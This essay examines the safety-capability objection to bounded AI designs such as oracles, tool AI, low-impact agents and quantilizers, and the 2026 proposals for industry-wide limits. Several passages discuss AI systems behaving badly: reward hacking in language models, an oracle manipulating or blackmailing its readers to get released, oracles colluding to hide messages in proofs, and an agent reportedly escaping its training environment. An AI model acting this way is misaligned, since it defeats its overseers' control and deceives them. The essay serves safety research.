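# The safety-capability dilemma as an objection to bounded AI designs

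## The objection and the designs it targets

Many proposals for making advanced AI safer limit what the system does. Its designers may let it only answer questions, have it recommend plans that people then carry out, or penalize it for changing the world too much. These bounded designs appeal to researchers because limiting what a system does also limits the harm a flawed goal can cause, so no one has to write down human values completely and correctly.

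The usual objection to bounded AI designs is the safety-capability dilemma, which holds that any limit tight enough to make a system safe also makes it too weak to do anything important. Yudkowsky explains it with a pair of scissors in *Safe but useless*, a 2016 entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Safety scissors are just sharp enough to cut paper, and somebody who works at it can still do some damage with them. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber removes the danger, but then the scissors can't cut paper. They might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky doesn't accept that as a defence unless someone can name something very useful that people could do by cutting clay. He makes the same complaint about an AI that can only confirm that theorems are provable.

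The entry words the accusation in two ways: this type of safety implies uselessness, and any AI powerful enough to be useful will still be unsafe. These are contrapositives, so they are the same claim, and one setting at which a design is both safe and useful would refute it.

Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who wants to study the matter mathematically use a rock as the ideal model of an agent with maximal safety and minimal usefulness. If an argument that some design is safe would apply just as well to a rock, it gives no reason yet to build the design. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about an AI that gives the same public advice to an attacker and a defender. Such an AI cannot fully help the defender without also equipping the attacker, though it can avoid adding to the harm by giving no advice at all, as a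 rock would.

### Why limit a system at all

An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

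Designers can seldom write what they want as a reward, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as points in a game or the approval of human raters. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour the designers would reject. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

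They also gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true objective are hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy but worsens the true objective. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one choice of rooms to another can never raise the proxy while lowering the true total. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second option twice as much.

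Harmless simplifications of this sort are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose among all policies, including ones that act at random, two objectives are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy's score while lowering the true one, but it doesn't show that training will find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. Several bounded designs depend on such a proxy being safe in that case.

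In practice, the failure often begins with the proxy and true reward rising together, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. The failure does not always occur. In experiments by Pan and colleagues that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) attribute the collapse to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break once people use it for control. This can happen in at least four ways. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will find them somewhat worse than their height suggested, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause. A strong search can reach extreme options, far outside the range in which the proxy tracked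 the goal. Other agents may also manipulate the proxy on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant think these problems tend to appear in roughly that order as optimisation gets stronger, and that the last two may give little or no warning while optimisation is still weak.

The harm a flawed goal causes depends on what the system can do. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine an AI whose goal is to filter spam from an account. A weak AI would sort messages, but a very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. Similarly, a very powerful AI whose goal is to cure a person's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. If that is right, greater capability makes a flawed goal more harmful, and limiting capability is worthwhile even when nobody can repair the goal.

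Reward hacking also occurs outside toy problems. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey it in current language models, where strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in its evaluator's training data. The evaluator's scores stop tracking quality on those outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is rare in the original model can become common in the optimised one. Reward hacking can also occur without training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models without any such training scored high on the reward they could observe but did poorly on hidden safety objectives.

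### Five ways to limit a system

An **oracle** is a system whose only action is to answer questions, a definition that goes back to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012). The design limits how the system can act on the world. Answers can still do harm if they manipulate the people who read them, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting the length of answers in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

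**Tool AI** analyses and recommends but leaves all action to people. An agent works out the best action and executes it, whereas a tool displays that action with the reasoning behind it, much as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI as an alternative to building agents, arguing that a general AI that worked this way could be extraordinarily useful and far safer.

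A **low-impact agent** may act, but it is penalized for how much it changes the world, whatever its goal. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the agent's score is its success at the goal minus μ times its impact, where μ is a weight. The penalty limits the size of the consequences without requiring designers to list the harmful ones in advance.

A **quantilizer** limits how hard the system optimises. It starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of actions such as the things a human might do, ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI, in *New paper* (2015), announcing the work of its research fellow Jessica Taylor, described the result as a compromise between a human and a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising.)

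A **myopic agent** is trained only on the reward of its current step, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero in the sum above. This limits its planning, because training gives it no incentive to set up a payoff several steps ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines this with an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later, so the agent can still learn long plans as long as the overseer finds them sensible.

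### The argument made exact

Let t be the setting of a design's limit, with a larger t for a looser limit. Let U(t) be the system's usefulness at that setting and R(t) its risk. Call the least usefulness that would justify building the system A, and the most risk that people would tolerate B. The objection is that no t satisfies both

U(t) ≥ A and R(t) ≤ B.

The rock is at the tight end, where risk and usefulness are both zero. If both rise with t, the looseness of the bound, then the risk is tolerable up to some loosest safe setting s, and the system is useful from some tightest useful setting m upwards. A workable design exists when m ≤ s. The dilemma is the claim that s < m, so that no setting is both safe enough and useful.

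For an oracle, t could be the permitted length of an answer. In a low-impact agent, t rises as μ falls, and in a quantilizer it rises as q shrinks. For a myopic agent, t is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. Tool AI is harder to describe this way, because in Karnofsky's account a program either executes its plan or displays it. The closest equivalent of t is how many recommendations people follow without checking them.

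Put this way, the argument rests on four assumptions:

1. One setting governs both usefulness and risk.
2. Usefulness and risk rise together as the limit loosens.
3. The levels A and B are fixed.
4. The safe range ends before the useful range begins.

The five designs fit these assumptions to different degrees, so each needs to be checked against them separately.

The cleaning robot is evidence against the idea that a single dial sets both safety and usefulness. Adding the bedroom to a proxy that counted only the attic makes the robot more useful and removes the possibility of hacking, without loosening any limit. A better proxy can lower R(t) at every t. The objection then has to be that no practical improvement of this kind closes the gap, which is a stronger claim than the scissors image suggests.

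Usefulness and risk also don't have to rise together. If usefulness means success at the true objective, the rise and collapse that Skalse and colleagues describe gives U(t) a peak, and loosening the limit past that peak reduces both usefulness and safety. A limited system could then do the job better than an unlimited one. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the peak may fall short of A or come at a setting where R(t) has already passed B. Risk may also rise in jumps if the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law set in one after another. Demski and Garrabrant warn that turning the quantilizer's setting seems to improve performance while raising risk "until (possibly sudden) failure".

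How much usefulness is enough depends on whether the system only has to do a given job or must also compete with rivals without such limits. The tolerable level of risk also varies. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited, and intend it for much more capable ones. They describe a Pareto frontier, a curve of the best available trade-offs, on which designers give up some of an agent's capacity for novel excellence in return for stronger evidence that its actions are beneficial. A designer choosing a point on this curve has no fixed threshold to clear. The curve measures evidence of safety because nobody can measure R(t) directly in a running system, and a design might be safe without anyone being able to know it.

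The objection assumes that an AI design stops being safe at a lower level of capability than the level at which it becomes useful. This assumption is really the argument's conclusion, since the other assumptions only reduce the question to comparing those two levels. It seems obvious for scissors, because the same edge cuts paper and skin, but someone has to show that it holds for an AI design.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise the problem against their own proposal. Designers could start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lower its weight, μ, until the agent does something useful. But a million reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the agent past the useful range into the dangerous one. There may be no safe range at all if news that the AI had acted would change economic policy or the future of AI. Armstrong and Levinstein don't estimate how likely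 either outcome is.

A small experiment in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) is evidence against this. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not be recovered. The penalty had a weight λ, which corresponds to μ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal, and when λ was small, it began to cause the side effect. At the default of 0.67, it reached the goal without trapping the crate. One grid with one known side effect is far from a superintelligence whose every action makes the news, but the result does refute the idea that the design's form alone rules out a setting that is both safe and useful.

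Even if a safe range exists, it may be too narrow to hit, especially if overshooting is fatal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a method that adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is very useful where mistakes are recoverable, but much less so where a single mistake would be fatal.

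## Too weak for the task or too weak against rivals

Critics who call a bounded design too weak may mean task insufficiency, where the limited system cannot do the job that would justify building it. Or they may mean competitive insufficiency, where it can do the job, but so much worse or more expensively than an unlimited system that people use the unlimited one. A bicycle is task-insufficient for crossing an ocean and competitively insufficient for delivering parcels across a city, where a courier firm with vans will take most of the customers.

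Yudkowsky's arguments are mostly about the task. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, thinks that competition sets the more important test.

### Why a weak system might never be enough

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky judges a safe system by whether it could perform a pivotal act, a single achievement large enough to end the danger from other, unsafe AI systems. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take.

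Yudkowsky argues that a lab that reaches a dangerous level of capability won't be alone there for long, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too. Building a weak, safe system doesn't stop them, so the leader has to use its AI to do that. People can't stop such rivals today because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so a system that succeeds must work out things its makers could not. Such a system would no longer be safe because of its weakness, and Yudkowsky therefore concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts.

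Yudkowsky thinks a system can't be strong enough for the one act and weak at everything else, because the best methods for solving a problem also solve similar problems. For example, no one can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Practice in a safe setting doesn't help much either, since a lab can't run a million failed attempts at burning all GPUs. The system would have to learn its skills on inexpensive, harmless tasks and carry them over to an expensive, dangerous one.

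Yudkowsky would accept a system that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people. In the notation of the previous section, the tolerable risk B is very high, and weak systems fail because the required usefulness A is also very high.

The objection depends mostly on two premises, that others will build dangerous systems soon and that only one decisive act can stop them. The second is more doubtful. Some tasks are beyond people today only because there are too few people to do them, not because they require thinking beyond ours. Suppose that inspectors could police a treaty on AI training if they could read all the code that runs in every large data centre. A million copies of a system that reads code no better than a competent engineer could do this, and people could understand every step. Yudkowsky considers one gentle proposal, in which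 GPT-4 improves public debate by posting well-sourced arguments on Twitter, and replies that this would not stop a reckless lab six months later. He is surely right about that proposal, but the premise is that no weak act of any kind would be enough, and the main evidence for it is that people have searched and found none. They would also have found none if safety came from many modest contributions, none of which looked decisive.

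Yudkowsky's Arbital encyclopedia is less absolute and poses an open problem: describe a limited AI that is much safer than an unlimited one and can still do something that prevents catastrophe. It suggests looking for a task whose goal is so easy to specify that designers would leave nothing important out, or one that a fixed, well-understood algorithm might do without ever modifying itself. Another possibility is a system whose options are few enough for people to foresee them all but still include a solution people would not have found. The theorem-checking AI from the previous section is the standard example of a design that falls short. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so people can trust the answer, but nobody has a plan for saving the world with such an AI. A plan like that would remove the charge of task insufficiency against the design, however much the system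 cost to run.

### Christiano's near-parity bar

In a comment on that open problem, Christiano says that Yudkowsky usually sets the bar too high but in this case should set it much higher. A safe AI that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work may be useful, but people would still deploy the cheaper one unless very good coordination prevented them. Christiano therefore asks for safe systems that can act in the world, including by acquiring resources, producing things and influencing politics, nearly as effectively as any unsafe system that the same underlying technology could produce.

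This changes what A is. For Yudkowsky, the size of the pivotal act fixes it. For Christiano, if V is the usefulness of the best unlimited system that current technology allows, the condition is

U(t) ≥ kV, with k only a little below 1.

The capability a bounded system needs to compete with rivals rises whenever the technology improves. A lab can't catch up by giving its system more computing power, because rivals can do the same with their unlimited systems. Either the lab has to reduce the handicap that the limit imposes, or someone has to stop the rivals from using V.

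Showing that a bounded system can do a particular task therefore does not answer Christiano. A lab might show that its oracle can design a vaccine, and its customers might still prefer an agent that also runs the trials. Such commercial pressure is a large part of the case against tool AI. Near-parity with unsafe systems does not fully answer Yudkowsky either. It removes the reason to choose an unsafe system, but some people will still choose one carelessly or out of malice, and in Yudkowsky's picture one such person is enough to cause a catastrophe.

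### How the speed of progress matters

The strength of each complaint depends on the speed of AI progress. In a fast takeoff, one project goes from modest to overwhelming capability within weeks or months. It then has no serious rivals, so it can use a safe system that wastes nine tenths of its resources, provided the system can still do the decisive task. In a slow takeoff, many projects advance side by side for years. A tenfold handicap is then ruinous, but weak systems have years to do useful work and governments have years to make rules.

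Safety researchers often assume a fast takeoff to plan for the worst. Christiano points out that this assumption is less cautious than it looks here, because it makes large gaps in efficiency seem tolerable. Someone planning for the worst should assume a fast takeoff where that would make things worse, but should also assume that only a small efficiency gap is tolerable. Yudkowsky accepted in reply that what counts as a limited but relevant AI depends on the kind of takeoff one expects.

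The handicap can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and a safe system costs h times as much as an unsafe one. The safe system will be as cheap as today's unsafe one after

ln h / ln g years.

With Christiano's tenfold cost, the delay is about two years if costs fall threefold a year and one year if they fall tenfold. Faster progress shortens the delay, but it also shortens the time a cautious lab has before its rivals become dangerous. Yudkowsky often puts that time at six months, in which case the safe system would arrive too late at either rate.

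The calculation assumes that the handicap stays the same size, which may be optimistic once AI does much of the research. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, expect AI's contribution to research to become the main influence on the pace of progress within a few years, Gizmodo reported. A lab that restricts the AI systems doing its research would then also improve its next models more slowly. If two labs start level, and the unrestricted one doubles its capability every six months while the restricted one grows at a rate 10 per cent lower, the first will have doubled ten times after five years and the second nine times, making the first twice as capable. Near-parity is therefore much harder to achieve when AI does the research than when people do.

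### The 2026 proposals for agreed limits

A bounded design can answer the competitive objection by lowering its alignment tax, the disadvantage it accepts for safety, and how far it can do so has to be measured. The alternative is a rule that also binds its rivals, and the leading labs began asking for one in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary.

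Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's experience is an example of what Christiano worries about.

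On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all frontier labs accept limits together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the aim as keeping people in control while AI keeps improving. Labs would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

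Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a limit with no number and no enforcer wouldn't constrain any lab, though labs and governments could supply both.

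They would also need a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models begin their training, in a stage called pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes at position i, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

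and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor under perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put the measure forward a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures, while accepting that this gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood.

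Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which labs apply after pretraining and which has produced much of the recent progress. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

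Labs could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives probability zero to every token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and think it may sometimes be unclear whether a change in training counts as cheating.

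Kaplan's remaining worry, the one most relevant to the safety-capability dilemma, is that if a rule limits only pretraining, labs will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Models also learn to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI riskier without much changing how useful it becomes.

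In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models as a group. The ratio is 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75. If the same held for the leading closed labs, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap had pushed everyone towards other methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little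 in perplexity, which suggests that a cap would slow progress even less.

None of these critics rejects agreed limits. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even the simple version if a reasonable third party administered it. Besides loss, Kaplan wants labs to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### What an enforceable limit would do to the objection

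An enforceable limit would first weaken the argument from pivotal acts. A pivotal act matters because it stops other people from building dangerous systems. If a rule already stops them, no AI has to, and ordinary achievements such as finding a treatment for a disease are enough to justify a bounded system. Yudkowsky answers that even universal restraint only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. The rule would therefore have to last and apply to everyone. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory federal rules and compatible international standards, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough for AI-accelerated development and that models and expertise cross borders.

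The effect on competition depends on what the rule limits. Perplexity is a property of the pretrained model, before its makers decide whether to turn it into an oracle or an agent. A limit on perplexity would therefore apply equally to both, and agents within the limit would keep winning customers. On its own, the limit could at most keep the level of capability that a bounded design must match from rising for a while.

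Requiring safeguards at each threshold could do much more. Let V(x) be the usefulness of an unlimited system built from a model of capability x, and suppose that a bounded system built from the same model delivers a fraction f of it. Without a rule the bounded system loses at every x. Now suppose that regulators allow unlimited systems only up to capability x₀, but allow bounded ones up to some higher level x₁, because their makers can show that people are still able to monitor and control them. The bounded system wins whenever

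f V(x₁) > V(x₀).

With Christiano's tenfold handicap, f is 1/10, and the stronger model has to be more than ten times as useful as the weaker one. With a handicap of 20 per cent, it has to be only a quarter more useful. Labs would then have a commercial reason to accept limits on what a system may do, because accepting them would let the labs use a stronger model. This works only if bounded designs are easier to show safe and someone competent judges the evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would place outside evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees. These evaluators could do the checking that Altman and Brockman did not assign to anyone.

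A temporary cap has another drawback. Larsen and colleagues warn that labs would keep discovering better algorithms that they couldn't yet use, and that these could leak to others or allow very rapid growth once the cap lifted. They still favour a cap because it provides extra time and would do net harm only if the later acceleration outweighed that benefit. For a bounded design, the acceleration would mean a sudden rise in V. The design might keep up if its developers had used the delay to reduce its handicap, but otherwise it would be as uncompetitive as before.

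## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

An oracle cannot move money, send emails or control machines. It affects the world only through the people who read its answers. People question an oracle because they mean to act on what it tells them, so its choice of answer influences what they do and can still lead to harm.

An oracle's answers can cause harm even if its designers reward it only for accuracy. Suppose they ask it whether a bank will fail this month and publish the answer. If the oracle answers yes, frightened customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it answers no, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would turn out to be accurate, so the reward does not favor the harmless one.

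Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle whose possible answers include at least one, e, that would lead its readers to release it, perhaps through blackmail or through advice with a hidden side effect. They also assume that release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward will choose e. They make these pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe against such an oracle should also be safe against weaker ones. They propose one design that makes e worthless to the oracle and another that removes e from its possible outputs.

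### The counterfactual oracle

If people shut an oracle down before reading its answer, it has no incentive to manipulate them, but it also has no incentive to answer well. The counterfactual oracle design avoids this problem by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, o. Then, with some small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the true value of F, scores the answer and pays the score as a reward. If no erasure happens, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

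I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The rule −(F − o)² is an example. If m is the mean of F in cases of erasure and v its variance, the expected score in those cases is −v − (m − o)². The answer affects only the second term, so the oracle does best by answering m. A manipulative answer earns nothing extra, because the reward is already fixed at zero whenever somebody reads it. The argument does require that the answer cannot corrupt the automated scorer.

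Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit, so a company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would have done best by predicting 10.5 for that company, because the prediction would have raised the company's profit from 6 to exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

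The counterfactual oracle therefore describes a world in which nobody has read its forecast. This is useful for warnings, because people want to know what will happen if they aren't warned, but less useful to an investor whose own trades will move the price. A machine must also be able to score the answer after an erasure. For example, people can ask whether a medical treatment works only if they will run the trial even when they never see the answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then base its answer on what people will do after reading the second's. Learning is slow too, because only erasures provide feedback. If they happen once in a hundred questions, a thousand training examples require a hundred thousand questions.

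Plans and designs are even harder, because a plan usually succeeds only if somebody reads it and carries it out, and an erasure prevents that.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers its designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". In a less restrictive version, the designers estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter.

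People always read these answers, so they can judge them afterwards in any way they like. Suppose the oracle must pick, from a list of n companies, the one whose shares will do best next week. If its pick comes r-th, a suitable reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The oracle can also advise a funder on which of several research projects is most promising. The funder could finance the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

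But the low-bandwidth oracle has no protection against self-fulfilling answers. It suits questions whose best answer doesn't change when an answer is announced. The question about the bank is among the worst to ask it, because naming an outcome makes that outcome likely.

The reward must also depend on only one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires a 10-bit message. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle might supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

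Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that both designs are safe and useful. If their assumptions hold, safety doesn't imply uselessness, since a good forecast of next year's harvest is worth having. But their conclusion doesn't show that either oracle could do anything as large as the critics have in mind.

### The critics and Byrnes's reply

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the dilemma as a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who doubts that it would help. Bob points out that an AI able to act could protect people from hostile AIs, whereas an oracle could only tell them how to protect themselves. If they ask the oracle how to build an AI that acts, and then build that AI, the oracle is as useful as the AI but no easier to make safe. Alice responds by putting the oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, cutting its answers to a few bits and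 fixing the time at which they arrive. Bob replies that even a choice between two policies could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

Others object that oracles would lose to agents commercially, because agents do more and do it faster. Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* responds to this objection, assuming for the sake of argument that researchers can build a capable oracle that answers truthfully and doesn't manipulate anyone. In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the essay has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but it remains a useful statement of the case for oracle research.

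Byrnes first argues that people could ask a weak oracle how to build a stronger one, or how to design a safe agent, and so reach the more useful system with better advice than they have now. This is persuasive given his assumption, but neither of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs could give that advice safely. The blueprint for an agent is long, no automated system can score it after an erasure, and people can't easily tell a sound blueprint from one with a hidden flaw. So the oracle would need to be trustworthy for some reason other than its limits, and whoever knew how to ensure that might be able to build a safe agent directly.

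Byrnes also argues that society will eventually have to solve the coordination problem. However good a safe design becomes, someone will always be able to gain by removing its restraints, so people must at some point agree not to. He thinks the oracle stage is a good place to stop, because oracles could already deliver many of the benefits of advanced AI and the rule would be easy to state: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) An inspector could check compliance with this rule more easily than whether an agent's impact is low enough. Turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would probably also take more work than deleting the restraints from an existing agent, though Byrnes is unsure how much more.

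This shows that oracles aren't the only design that needs coordination. But people are more tempted to break an agreement when they gain more by it, and if agents greatly outperform oracles, people who stop at oracles give up a lot. A commenter on the essay gives the example of high-frequency trading, where leaving people out is itself an advantage because it makes the system faster. Byrnes's rule is easier to check than a limit on agents, but it may therefore be harder to sustain. His essay doesn't establish which matters more.

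### The provability oracle

Alice's last proposal is the theorem-checking AI, Yudkowsky's example of a safe but useless design. People choose a theorem in advance, and the oracle looks for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. A separate checker then outputs the only bit people see, a 1 if it accepts the proof and a 0 if not, and Alice destroys the checker with thermite. People can trust a 1 however hostile the oracle is, but a 0 means only that the oracle supplied no valid proof. Bob agrees this might work but thinks Alice has made the oracle useless.

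Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that the box would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own research would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up theorems. If the oracle also suggested theorems, it would again have a rich channel for influencing the design of future AI. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* adds that humanity can't simply agree to build only provability oracles.

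One bit is more useful than it sounds, though. A commenter on the dialogue notes that the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Many practical problems take that form.

Repeated questions could also recover the proof itself. In the 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano imagined putting each question to a fresh system that cared above all about avoiding punishment for failure. People would ask whether a proof of length 1 exists, then of length 2, and so on until they got a yes. They would then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue digit by digit. This yields the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no system can choose one that carries a hidden message. A more efficient version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion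 symbols long.

Commenters pointed out that the systems might each predict what the others would do and all withhold the innocent proofs, so that the only proof left would contain a message. Christiano first defended the scheme but later added that it doesn't work at all. As with the pair of 5-bit oracles, the safety of one short answer doesn't guarantee the safety of many.

### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

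AI systems can now prove theorems of the kind Alice had in mind. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that its model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked mostly on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem was 129 pages long and took people months to verify.

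Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Alice's own example. The proof, made with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, it was certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. One checker took less than half an hour to check the whole proof, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

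Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the system that finds it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to make sure that the checker is sound and that the theorem is the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains the necessary tests in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, and points out that Lean has had a bug that undermined its soundness. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard on 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

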